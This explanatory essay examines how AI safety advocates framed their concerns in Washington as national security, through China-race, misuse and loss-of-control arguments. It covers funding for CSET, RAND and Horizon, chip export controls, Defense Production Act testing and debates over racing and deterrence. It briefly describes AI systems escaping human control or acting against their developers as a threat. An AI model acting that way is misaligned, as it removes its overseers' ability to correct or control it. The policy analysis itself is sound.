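# National-security arguments for AI safety in Washington: the access they bought and what it cost

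## How AI safety advocates came to Washington, and three ways of calling AI a security threat

AI safety advocates are people and organisations who work to prevent large-scale harm from advanced AI, including its escape from human control. They work in universities, charities, think tanks and some AI companies. From about 2018, a number of advocates took their concerns to Washington, where many presented them as a matter of national security, often as part of the competition between the United States and China. Defenders of this approach say that nobody in Congress or the White House would have listened to anything else, while critics say that the advocates helped to speed up the race they feared.

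The harms in question are misuse and loss of control. Misuse is harm that people do with AI's help, such as a cyberattack or the making of a biological weapon. Loss of control is harm that an AI system does by acting against the intentions of its developers or users. A company can limit misuse by training its system to refuse dangerous requests and by shutting out untrusted customers, but neither step helps much if the system itself causes the harm. Most of the worry concerns frontier models, the most capable at a given time, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

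### Three versions of the security argument

A security argument is any case for AI policy that rests on national security. Advocates and lobbyists in Washington have used three, each about a different danger.

- **The China-race argument.** The United States must stay ahead of China in AI. A lobbyist might say: "If Beijing gets the most powerful AI first, it will dominate the battlefield and write the rules for everyone else."
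- **The misuse argument.** AI will help criminals, terrorists or hostile states to do serious harm. A lobbyist might say: "Somebody with a grudge and a laptop could soon get expert help with a bioweapon, so test these models before they go on sale."
- **The loss-of-control argument.** Uncontrolled AI is itself a threat to the nation. A lobbyist might say: "Nobody knows how to control a system smarter than its makers, and if one gets loose it won't matter whose flag was on the building."

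"AI is a national security issue" and "we are in a competition with China" are therefore separate claims. A gang that uses an American model to shut down American hospitals threatens national security even if China isn't involved, and so does a system that escapes its operators in California. The remedies for different threats can also conflict. On national security grounds, a senator who fears misuse has a reason to vote for compulsory testing of new models, while one who fears losing a race with China has a reason to vote against it because it might slow American companies down.

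Some advocates combine the versions, for instance by arguing that a lead over China would give the leader time to make AI safe. That position is coherent, but it also requires that the leader use the time for safety.

### Securitisation

Scholars of international relations call this political process securitisation. The idea comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of researchers around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, who set it out with Jaap de Wilde in 1998. On their account, an issue becomes a security issue when someone with authority persuades an audience that a danger threatens the survival of something it values, traditionally the state. Officials can then take measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as acting in secret or outside the usual procedures. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) points out that this can happen whether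 or not the danger is real. Calling an issue securitised therefore does not imply that the danger is invented.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells applied the theory to 25 documents and statements on AI from American government bodies, technical organisations and the press. They found two ways of talking in the government texts. Threat talk names an adversary, stresses urgency and justifies exceptional action, while risk talk concerns diffuse future harms and leads to precautions within ordinary regulation. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was mainly risk talk, since "risk" and "regulation" were the most common labels the researchers gave its text, at 42.24% and 20.32%. Scientific and technical organisations, however, mostly described AI as a danger to humanity. The sample was small and the researchers picked the texts, so the study is better evidence that these ways of talking exist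 than of how common each one is.

The last contrast matters for AI safety advocates because most of them were first concerned about a danger to humanity. To make their case in Washington, they had to restate it as a danger to the United States, which, unlike humanity, has rivals.

### How Washington makes AI policy

Most bills in Congress never leave committee, but the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), passes every year, so members attach measures to it that would probably not pass alone. The armed services committees manage the bill, and a proposal with a defence rationale gets in more easily. This alone gives anyone with an AI proposal a practical reason to talk about security, whatever they believe about China.

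Presidents can act without Congress by executive order, which tells federal agencies how to use powers they already have. But the next president can cancel such an order, as Donald Trump did with Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

The Commerce Department also has a good deal of power over AI because it writes most of the export controls that restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad, chiefly to China. Its officials can tighten or loosen these controls by publishing a rule, without a vote in Congress. Small technical changes have large effects, since a performance threshold determines which chips need an export licence and the Entity List names foreign firms that American suppliers may not freely serve. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review essay critical of the policy,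 lists four main packages of these rules, beginning in October 2022. The department also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models and was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025.

In all of these places, staff do much of the work. Congressional aides draft amendments, and officials at the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign and defence policy staff, settle disagreements between departments. In 2018, few of them knew much about machine learning. An organisation that could supply or train people who did could gain access without winning a public argument.

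### The institutions and the money

Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources and came to treat catastrophic risk from AI as a priority.

Its largest early grant in Washington went to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* dates the founding grant to January 2019 and puts it at $55 million over five years. The foundation's staff thought that the national security community was too absorbed in technological superiority, which is "not synonymous with security" because it does nothing to prevent accidents. They took this point from *Technology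 Roulette*, a report by the former Navy secretary Richard Danzig. They also thought that single-minded pursuit of superiority could make the worst risks, including arms-race dynamics, much worse. And they worried that CSET might draw the government into regulating AI too early.

One of CSET's stated goals was to prepare its staff and students for key roles in the policy community. The founding team already had plenty of government experience. William Hannas had been the CIA's main analyst of Chinese science and technology from open sources, and Michael Sulmeyer had worked on cyber policy at the Pentagon. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had worked at Open Philanthropy and then done research in Beijing.

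CSET received another $8 million in January 2021 and then, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*, $38.92 million over three years. (Good Ventures is the foundation through which Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, make their gifts.) Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, reported the later grant as $42 million and the total as more than $100 million; the foundation's figures add up to $101.92 million. CSET's other supporters gave much less. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* grant, for CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, was $3 million.

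The founding director was Jason Matheny, whose career connects most of the institutions in this story. He had researched risks to human survival at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and then run IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. Open Philanthropy listed his possible departure as a risk to the grant and said it would have to reconsider its support if he left. In 2021 he left for the White House, where, CSET reported, he held three titles at once across the NSC and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the president's science office. The foundation still gave CSET the $38.92 million that August.

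Matheny had also sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which did more than any other official body of its time to establish AI as a security issue in Washington. Congress created it through section 1051 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2019, and it operated until October 2021. Its mandate, as quoted in NSCAI's *Final Report*, began with national competitiveness and technological advantage, and listed the risks of military use and ethical concerns further down. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The 15 members named in NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* include Safra Catz of Oracle, Andrew Jassy of Amazon and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Matheny was the only one who had come from existential risk research, and the commission mostly used the language of the China-race argument. Its March 2021 report, as quoted by HSToday, described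 China as "determined to surpass us in AI leadership".

In July 2022 Matheny became president and chief executive of RAND, a research organisation that has advised the Pentagon since the 1940s, and he still held the post in October 2026 (RAND 2026). Open Philanthropy's money followed him there. *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a gift of $10.5 million in October 2023 for Matheny to spend at his discretion. On the same terms, Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million for a technology policy training programme and a research fund. It also gave $6 million to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center and $14 million for biosecurity work. Another $2.5 million in May 2025 paid for, among other things, a new research centre on China, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. These five gifts total $38.5 million. That is far from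 enough to control RAND, which has more than 380 funders. RAND's *How We're Funded* attributes most of its research to government agencies, universities and other nonprofit sponsors. But $38.5 million is a large sum for one subject, and RAND's president decided how to use it.

The Horizon fellowships, which began inside Open Philanthropy as the Technology Policy Fellowship, placed people in government offices. The first cohort cost $2,869,940, and Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* lists all 15 fellows and their hosts. Ten went to think tanks and other nonprofits, including Brookings, Carnegie and CSET. The other five went into government: the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, a Senate Commerce subcommittee, the federal cybersecurity agency, the Pentagon's policy office and the health department.

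Remco Zwetsloot, who had helped to launch CSET, ran the programme and then turned it into an independent nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. He explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that fellows get about ten weeks of part-time training, talk to possible hosts until they find a match, then work there full time for a year or two. Horizon funds the placement, and most fellows earned $105,000 a year, so a congressional office could gain an AI specialist at little or no cost to its own budget. Zwetsloot said that Horizon took no policy positions, let fellows and hosts set their own agenda, and refused money from donors who wanted particular policy outcomes. He also wanted a broad base of funders, which Horizon still lacked in 2023, when Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute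 for Public Service*, a compilation of grant data. Horizon was still recruiting in the summer of 2026, for its 2027 cohort, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

Three other people went from CSET to White House roles. Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown cybersecurity scholar on CSET's founding team, later advised the Biden White House on AI. Tarun Chhabra took a White House technology post. Saif Khan, who had written CSET papers calling for controls on chip exports to China, joined the NSC staff in 2021 as director for technology and national security.

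### Influence on paper and influence by inference

The documents establish who paid whom and who held which post. They also show unusually clearly how some advice became law. Before its final report, NSCAI published *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), with an appendix of draft legislative language that committee staff could use. The final report says that Congress had already adopted a number of the commission's recommendations in the NDAA for fiscal year 2021, which anyone can check against the statute. This is evidence of the commission's influence, but only weak evidence of the influence of AI safety advocates, since only one of the 15 commissioners was sympathetic to them.

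The network's own achievements are harder to establish. Transformer, citing a report in WIRED, attributes the key work on the 2022 export controls to people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, including Matheny, Chhabra and Buchanan. The Cairo Review essay makes a stronger claim, that former CSET officials drove the administration's efforts and heavily influenced Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. Neither source is neutral. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also funded CSET, and the Cairo Review essayist considers the controls a costly mistake.

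Careers like these are good evidence that advisers had the opportunity to influence policy, but much weaker evidence of what decided it, since Sullivan and his colleagues might have reached the same policy with other advisers. Khan's published papers also show what he wanted before he took office. Other people were urging Sullivan and his colleagues towards the same policy. Transformer dates American fear of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Defence contractors took up the theme at once, and in 2018, a year before CSET opened, Mark Zuckerberg was warning the Senate about Chinese competitors.

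## The case that safety had to be argued as national security to be heard

The main defence of the security argument is practical. Its defenders say an adviser who warned Congress or the White House about losing control of AI would have got a polite meeting and little else, but could win money, laws and a government post by talking about national security. In Transformer, Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, described the China version of this tactic as an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." She asks whose agendas the rivalry with China serves, so she wasn't recommending the tactic, which makes her remark more credible. But she was talking about Washington in general and gave no examples.

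Some defenders also sincerely believe that an American lead would make AI safer. The practical defence depends instead on several claims about how Washington works, some much better supported than others.

### From a staffer's inbox to a government post

Congressional offices have little attention to give any one issue. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue between Orpheus and hath, two users of the online forum LessWrong, is the most detailed first-person account. Orpheus, who then worked at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023, most of them arranged by cold email. The typical staffer had about a hundred priorities, knew that AI was important, and was grateful to anyone who could explain what a large language model was. Staffers themselves asked how Congress could regulate AI without losing to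 China.

Many of them also took the risk of extinction seriously and were glad somebody else was thinking about it, though they had no plans to work on it themselves. About one office in ten was considering a bill of its own or a large part in someone else's. Orpheus counted roughly four staffers who cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help advance legislation. These responses count against the claim that lawmakers would have laughed at the subject. A defender can reply that a sympathetic meeting isn't worth much if AI stays at number 60 on the list.

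Policymakers' attention can also be brief. In 2026 the head of a think tank wrote in *The current bottleneck is political will* that Anthropic's model Fable 5 had opened a short window of interest, but that policymakers were still worried about the wrong risks. The writer admitted a stake in the argument, since the think tank exists to brief policymakers.

China was already a priority across Washington. According to Phenomenal World (2025), the first Trump administration's 2017 National Security Strategy was the first to treat China's economic rise as an immediate military threat. The defence bill for fiscal year 2019 then barred the government from buying equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. An adviser who connects AI to China can therefore present AI as part of a priority an office already has, rather than persuading the office to adopt a new one.

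*Making a conservative case for alignment* describes how staff at the technology company AE Studio tried this on Republicans in 2024. ("Alignment" is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.) They met members of the House AI task force, senior congressional staffers and think-tank researchers. They began with technical basics, such as how little anyone understands about the inner workings of AI models, then gave examples of poor security at the leading AI companies and of Chinese theft of intellectual property. They wrote that the examples of theft did a lot to convey the urgency. Once they grasped the point, some listeners proposed remedies of their own, including more money for the AI Safety Institute and preparations for AGI at the Pentagon. The staff found that technological supremacy and national security "consistently resonated".

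The same AE Studio staff presented loss of control to Republicans as part of the race with China, arguing that an AGI nobody controls would threaten American sovereignty as much as one built in China. This is the strongest form of the practical defence, because it gets listeners who care about China to worry about control. But the staff were reporting on their own pitch, and they acknowledged that the programme they asked the government to fund was the kind of research their company does. They also didn't describe any meetings in which they left supremacy out, so there is no comparison between pitches with and without it.

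Advocates also had a reason to avoid the word "safety". AE Studio's *Alignment can be the "Military-Grade Engineering" of AI* describes policymakers and investors who hear it and immediately think of compliance costs, delay and lost market share. The company instead presented alignment as a source of better weapons and products, citing the F-16 fighter as a historical parallel. If that is true, safety requires no trade-off and a hawk can support it out of self-interest. But the pitch gives lawmakers no reason to vote for any safety measures that do slow developers down.

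Even an interested office is a long way from passing a law. Orpheus and hath discuss the many points at which a bill can fail, and in 2023 any bill needed support from both parties, because Democrats held the Senate and Republicans the House. Staffers kept asking Orpheus for draft legislation, and Orpheus later wished there had been some to give them. The armed services committees, with their expert staff and annual defence bill, offer a way round part of this problem. *Aligning AI safety projects with a Republican administration*, a strategy essay from the end of Biden's term, pointed to a financial advantage as well, because the Defense Department is far better funded than the Commerce Department and Republicans are less likely to cut it.

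Presidents can act faster than Congress where a statute allows it, and some of the most useful statutes concern trade and defence. One is the Export Control Reform Act, which Cremean (2026) treats as central to the attempt to balance innovation, technological advantage and security in AI. Another is the Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for the national defence. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* judged that the DPA's application to AI "can be substantial".

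Biden used the Defense Production Act in his 2023 order on AI. Ben Buchanan, by then the president's special adviser on AI, told the Washington AI Network (2024) that this "wartime authority" compelled companies to give the Commerce Department detailed results of their safety tests before they released a system. The department was to base its questions on guidance from the AI Safety Institute, for instance on testing whether a system would help somebody make a biological weapon. The order did not limit what companies could build, and the government could not make them publish their results. Buchanan said it was up to Congress to decide what more the government could compel.

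In this case a defence power served safety directly, as the defenders promise. But Buchanan's example was a misuse threat, and the government could have given the same reason even if China had no AI industry.

The order's legal basis was also doubtful. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argued that parts of it exceeded the DPA, which earlier presidents had used for shortages and production crises. A similar dispute broke out in 2026 over a directive affecting Anthropic's models. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23. According to War on the Rocks, a defence policy publication, the company argues that no statute covers the directive, that the emergency economic powers law exempts informational materials, and that Congress must clearly authorise a step of this size. Export law suits chips, which cross borders, but it is a poor fit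 for a foreign user querying a model on an American server, because no software leaves the country. The president's existing powers are therefore stronger against China's hardware supply than against American developers, whom most safety policy would have to restrain.

The last part of the mechanism is personnel. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan says that a group of about five, including CSET alumni, arrived at the White House in 2021 convinced that computing power would decide who led in AI. Several had worked out the theory in print in 2019 and 2020. Jake Sullivan gave them "a lot of rope" while Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine absorbed most of the government. After a long fight between departments, the chip controls came out in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT.

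Buchanan added that the controls "don't need AGI assumptions". The group justified them by pointing to the use of advanced chips in nuclear weapons work and codebreaking, and he considers that justification entirely true. His account is good evidence that a few experts with security credentials could change policy before the public cared, but weaker evidence that they changed *safety* policy, since the official reasons included neither accidents nor loss of control.

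### What working in Washington may do to the advocates

If advocates were penalised for dissenting on China, that may have changed what they believed as well as what they said. In 2024 a congressional commission on China called for a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI, and people on the Effective Altruism Forum argued about whether their movement had encouraged it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had heard that many policy people close to Open Philanthropy had been hawkish on China for years. He labelled much of this rumour, gave even odds that key leaders agreed with the most hawkish writing on AI, and asked senior people at the foundation and at RAND to say where they stood.

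Habryka was unsure, but his best explanation was that people mostly took up these views after spending time in Washington, where being seen as friendly to China was very damaging. It was even harder to argue both that AI would be enormously powerful and that there was no urgent need to beat China to it, so people who worked on policy began to adopt the local view.

Another participant remembered CSET differently. They said it was known under Jason Matheny for opposing escalation, and that its early research debunked inflated claims about China's progress in AI. In their account, the staff did this work because they believed the findings and because false fears in the security community made a race more likely. The participant conceded that some of the same people had supported export controls, which were harder to classify as hawkish or not. Habryka thought the controls were clearly hawkish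 because the case for them was about beating China. Someone else found two people from CSET on the commission's witness list. On a quick reading, neither had clearly urged an arms race.

None of this settles what anyone privately believed. In 2019, Open Philanthropy published its reasons for founding CSET and warned against the single-minded pursuit of superiority. That fits the reply better than the rumour, but Habryka suggests that people changed afterwards.

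Orpheus felt a related pressure in 2023, though it was about frankness in general, not China. Orpheus and hath describe a culture that discouraged advocates from telling officials what they thought. Orpheus accepted that some people in Washington would lose standing by being fully direct, but was surprised by how strong the pressure was. Much of it came from other advocates. A fairly prominent figure in AI governance told Orpheus not to hold the meetings at all, and others feared that clumsy newcomers would harm existing work. Orpheus seldom opened with loss of control and later said it deserved more emphasis.

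So advocates may have overestimated the harm candour would do them, because they learned to expect it from each other and rarely tested it on lawmakers. Habryka's explanation supports the defence's claim that advocates suffered for dissenting. But it also weakens the defence, because an advocate who mentions China only to get a hearing can stop when the drawbacks become too great, while one who has come to believe in the race has less reason to stop.

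### Taking the race as given

Some defenders concede that the race is a bad idea but say it is too late to oppose it. Around the change of administration, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum who rejected the race predicted that many in the movement would answer that "the train has left the station". They would argue that the movement lacked the power to change what policymakers wanted, and that AGI might arrive before it gained that power. Opposing the race or calling for international frameworks would only marginalise the movement, so it would do better to help slow China down and lobby for whatever small safety improvements it could get.

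*Aligning AI safety projects with a Republican administration* recommends that safety projects focus on where they overlap with American security and economic interests, and that new projects at the very least avoid proposals that go against those interests. Its model case is closer monitoring of the chip supply chain, which would reduce smuggling to China and teach the government to keep track of the hardware on which dangerous systems might run. The approach also covers better security at AI companies and limits on AI that could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but not treaties devoted purely to AI safety. The essay lists PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, among the efforts unlikely to succeed under Trump.

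The list is sensible if the premise is right. *The AGI awakeness valley of doom*, an essay written after the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, disputes the premise. It argues that Washington was in a general technology race with China and had not come to see AI as a struggle for survival. Other concerns still got attention, and officials disagreed about basic matters such as how much weight to give economic dominance, the issue behind the dispute over chip exports. If so, advocates still had time to argue about the direction of policy.

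The premise is also hard to reconcile with Buchanan's pride in having got the government to act before AI became a mainstream subject. If a handful of people could bring about the chip controls, then people like them also had some influence over the race and can't treat it purely as a fact of nature.

### Competing and managing the risk at once

Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, and Grace Werner offer a more ambitious version of the defence in *America First Meets Safety First* (2025). They propose a dual-track strategy in which the United States competes hard with China and negotiates with it over dangers that threaten both.

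Brundage and Werner begin by claiming that China will have very powerful AI whatever Washington does. In their view, export controls have slowed China's progress but only postponed the result, because China has plenty of skilled engineers and will eventually get more computing power, and each tenfold increase in that power brings a much smaller gain in performance. Since the United States can't have a monopoly, Americans will have to live with the accidents and misuse of Chinese systems too. They also warn against frightening Beijing. If the Communist Party came to see American AI as a threat to its rule, it might cut corners on safety, merge its AI companies into one national champion, or move sooner against Taiwan. Brundage and Werner want Washington to reassure Beijing that it doesn't intend to use AI to destabilise the Party's authority.

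Their precedent is the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union competed over nuclear weapons and reactors while signing arms control agreements and setting up hotlines. For AI they suggest that each side could verify the other's promises by tracking the use of computing power, much as the two powers ran a joint experiment to check compliance with nuclear treaties. They admit that the split can't be clean, because a safety technique may also make a system more useful to an army.

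They also argue that Trump could do this more easily than people assume. He likes bilateral deals, and he cares less than his predecessors did about a liberal international order, which had been a constant source of friction with Beijing. In January 2025 he also spoke of AI as "the rabbit that gets away". So an advocate can keep the language of American leadership and still ask for cooperation.

The Biden administration tried something like it in May 2024, when American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to talk about AI. Buchanan told the Washington AI Network that the meeting was candid and constructive, and that it changed nothing about the chip controls. Talks and chip controls could therefore coexist, but talks that leave the competition unchanged may be too limited to reduce the risk.

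A stronger case came in the spring of 2026, when three Americans went to Shanghai and Beijing to talk specifically about loss of control. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes the trip. Steven Kelly, a retired FBI agent who served twice on the NSC staff, brought a method for spotting early signs of loss of control that he and his colleagues had adapted from intelligence work. Mark Beall had been the first director of AI strategy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and Karson Elmgren had worked at RAND, CSET and OpenAI. They told their hosts that neither country could manage the danger alone, and that making common cause "is not a concession". AI was on the agenda when Trump and Xi met in Beijing a few weeks later.

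People with this background are less likely to be called naive when they say such things in Washington, and the defenders can fairly cite Kelly and Beall as security experts who took up the loss-of-control argument. But the trip doesn't show that the China-race argument made the talks possible. Progress in AI may have worried both governments anyway, and the travellers' message was that Americans and Chinese face this danger together.

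### What the defence must show

Sacks, AE Studio and Buchanan together make a good case that security arguments open doors. To justify the advocates' choice, the defence has to establish more than that:

1. The argument was necessary. Advocates must have lacked another way to be heard that would have worked about as well. It matters here which version they needed. Expert committee staff, the defence bill, the DPA and a career in intelligence are all available to somebody who talks about bioweapons or runaway systems. Only the claim that China is already on every office's list favours the China-race argument in particular, so a defender of that version has to show that the misuse and loss-of-control versions would have failed without it. Meetings in which advocates left China out are the best test.

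2. It yielded safety policy. Access is a means, and a White House post or a line in the defence bill counts only if it led to rules, institutions or research that make misuse or loss of control less likely, and that would not have come about anyway. Compulsory test results under the DPA pass the first part of this test. Chip controls pass only if the time they buy goes into safety.

3. Its costs were bearable. The gains must outweigh whatever the argument did to speed up the race, to help companies that oppose regulation, and to damage the advocates' credibility and alliances. These are harder to count than the gains, because a meeting or a clause in a bill appears at once, while a lost ally or a more suspicious Beijing may take years to notice.

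## The view that staying ahead of China is itself a safety measure

Many people who made the China-race argument believed it, so the practical defence, that advocates had to talk about China to get a hearing, doesn't describe them. Two weeks before Trump's second inauguration, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, wrote in The Wall Street Journal that the new administration could establish "a historic advantage for the U.S. and the free world" (Amodei and Pottinger 2025). A month earlier, *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues 2024), which Jason Matheny and Eric Schmidt co-wrote, had urged the United States to work with its allies to secure "democratic advantage" in frontier AI. Matheny had spent years studying risks to human survival, so he must have known about the danger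 that worried other advocates.

### How a lead is supposed to make AI safer

On this view, a close race makes everybody less careful, so a wider gap between the United States and China makes AI safer, provided the leader uses the extra time to reduce risks. A careful developer that is a year ahead of its nearest rival can hold a new model back for three months of testing, fix what it finds and still be ahead. With a one-month lead, it has to choose between the tests and first place, and both its managers and its government will be tempted to choose first place. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends extending the American lead "to buy more time to manage risks" and to gain leverage in international negotiations.

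Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument at length in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and expected it to automate AI research, producing far more capable systems within about a year. Researchers would need time in that period to check that each new system still did what they intended. He argued that with a two-year lead, the United States could give up part of it to get safety right, but with a two-month lead it would almost certainly rush ahead for fear that China was doing the same.

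The reasoning also requires that a Chinese victory be worse than a disappointment for American companies, since otherwise nobody would accept much danger to prevent it. Amodei told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that a large number of very intelligent systems, able to control anything that can be controlled virtually, would be a source of great power. An essay he had published shortly before describes what China might do with that power.

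Amodei wrote *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* just after the Chinese company DeepSeek had alarmed investors with its cheap and capable models. He predicted that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would need millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, he argued, both it and the United States would have such AI. China might then pull ahead, because it could direct more talent and money into military uses and had a large industrial base. If it could not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. Because AI can help to build better AI, he wrote, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

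Amodei's argument in the essay was about power. He said the goal was to stop authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance, and that he did not want to deny them the medical and scientific benefits of AI. He did not say there that the lead would give developers time to make AI safe. Anthropic's statement on the Paris AI summit in February 2025 likewise listed the need for democracies to keep the lead and the risks of AI as two separate topics. In early 2025, Amodei's public case read as though he held both concerns without believing that a lead would reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

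He didn't trust democracies with every use of AI, either. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, the central demand of his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* was that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

### Racing, deterrence and chips

People who agree that a Chinese victory would be a disaster can still disagree about how to prevent one. Amodei's first answer was in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), an essay mostly about the benefits of AI. He proposed an "entente", a term he took from RAND, in which a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, develop AI quickly and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer to share the benefits with a widening group of countries that supported it, until even its worst adversaries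 were better off giving up the competition. He presented this as a route to peace and democracy, and said little in that argument about safety from runaway systems. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, later called the strategy a threat to American security.

Aschenbrenner also wanted the United States to win and then bargain, but he thought the government should run the effort, and he predicted that it would set up a national AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that China would accept limits only once it was clear that it would lose, and that the United States should then offer it a share of the peaceful benefits in return for giving up the race.

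Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, rejected winning in this way. *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), which he wrote with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, argues that China, like any great power, would not sit still while a rival built a system that could dominate it. It would spy on the project, then sabotage it with cyberattacks, and in the extreme case bomb the data centres. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and urges governments to make the threat clear and stable. It argues that a national project modelled on the Manhattan Project would provoke these attacks.

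So Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hoped that mutual fear would provide the time Aschenbrenner hoped to get from a lead. If each side expects sabotage when it rushes to build superintelligence, neither rushes, and a lead of two months or two years matters much less. The weakness is that each government must believe the other would act and must be able to see what the other is doing, as satellite photographs of missile silos allowed in nuclear deterrence.

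They did want the United States to compete, particularly in making chips at home and building military drones, so the paper doesn't oppose rivalry. Still, it seems somewhat at odds with Wang's earlier advice. The day after he attended Trump's inauguration, about six weeks before the paper came out, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement in which, as Transformer recounts, he told the president that "America Must Win the AI War".

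Chips also play a different role in each of the three texts. Amodei treats them as decisive. He called well-enforced export controls the only thing that could keep China from getting millions of chips, and argued that smugglers might hide $1 billion worth but not $100 billion. DeepSeek's success didn't change his mind, because he judged that its model came close to American models seven to ten months older, at a cost roughly in line with the usual fall in prices. Anthropic kept to this view. Tarun Chhabra (2025), who had left the White House to work for the company, told senators that chips and the tools to make them were the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. He also said that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough.

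Aschenbrenner had less faith in export controls. He thought China could make adequate chips itself and build power stations faster than the United States. He also thought American companies were leaking research secrets that might be worth more than the chips being withheld. His priority was therefore to secure the laboratories. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted governments to track chips much as they track enriched uranium, to keep them from terrorists and rogue states, which is partly in China's interest too.

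### A worked example with invented numbers

Whether racing is worth the danger depends on quantities nobody knows, but simple arithmetic shows which ones matter. The numbers here are invented.

Suppose that if the United States holds back, a rival has a 20% chance of winning the race and the chance that somebody loses control of a powerful system is 5%. If the United States races, the rival's chance falls to 10%, but the chance of losing control rises to 10%. Suppose also that a loss of control does 100 units of harm. The expected harm of each policy is the sum of each disaster's probability multiplied by its harm.

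| Harm if the rival wins | Expected harm if the US races | Expected harm if it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (as bad as losing control) | 10 + 10 = 20 | 5 + 20 = 25 |
| 50 (half as bad) | 10 + 5 = 15 | 5 + 10 = 15 |
| 20 (one fifth as bad) | 10 + 2 = 12 | 5 + 4 = 9 |

In this example, racing lowers the risk of a Chinese victory by ten percentage points and raises the risk of human extinction by five, so it is worthwhile only if a Chinese victory would be more than half as bad as extinction. Two people could agree on these probabilities and still support opposite policies, because one thinks a Chinese victory would be almost as bad as extinction and the other thinks people would at least survive it.

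Some effective altruists had nearly this argument online in 2024, over a congressional commission's proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project. One participant thought that pushing for an arms race was bad even if there was only a 5% chance that alignment was hard. Someone replied that many supporters of racing consider an AI aligned with China's values about as bad as a catastrophic loss of control, so a 5% chance wouldn't settle the matter for them if China had a greater than 5% chance of reaching AGI. Another objected to that comparison because China's values presumably include humans existing and mostly having good lives.

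The 5% does not settle whether to race, but the reply compares the wrong things. The decision depends on how much racing changes the chance of disaster and the chance that China wins. Suppose there is a 5% probability that alignment is hard, and racing leads to disaster only in that case. Racing then adds at most five points of risk. If it also cuts China's chance of winning from 20% to 10%, somebody who thinks the two outcomes equally bad should race. If it adds the full five points and cuts China's chance only from 20% to 17%, the same person should not, even though China's total chance is well above 5%.

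The harm from a rival's victory is the hardest number to estimate. An authoritarian government may fall, whereas extinction is permanent, which is a reason to put the harm well below 100. Amodei's claim that a temporary lead could become durable is a reason to put it higher, since the claim would apply to an authoritarian country's lead too. A rival that won might also lose control of its own system, so its victory could cause both disasters.

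The example assumes that racing makes a loss of control more likely, which Aschenbrenner disputed. Suppose the United States races, gets well ahead and uses the lead for testing, so that the chance of losing control drops from 5% to 3%. Racing then reduces both dangers, so it is worthwhile however bad a Chinese victory would be. This conclusion depends on whether the leader would actually slow down.

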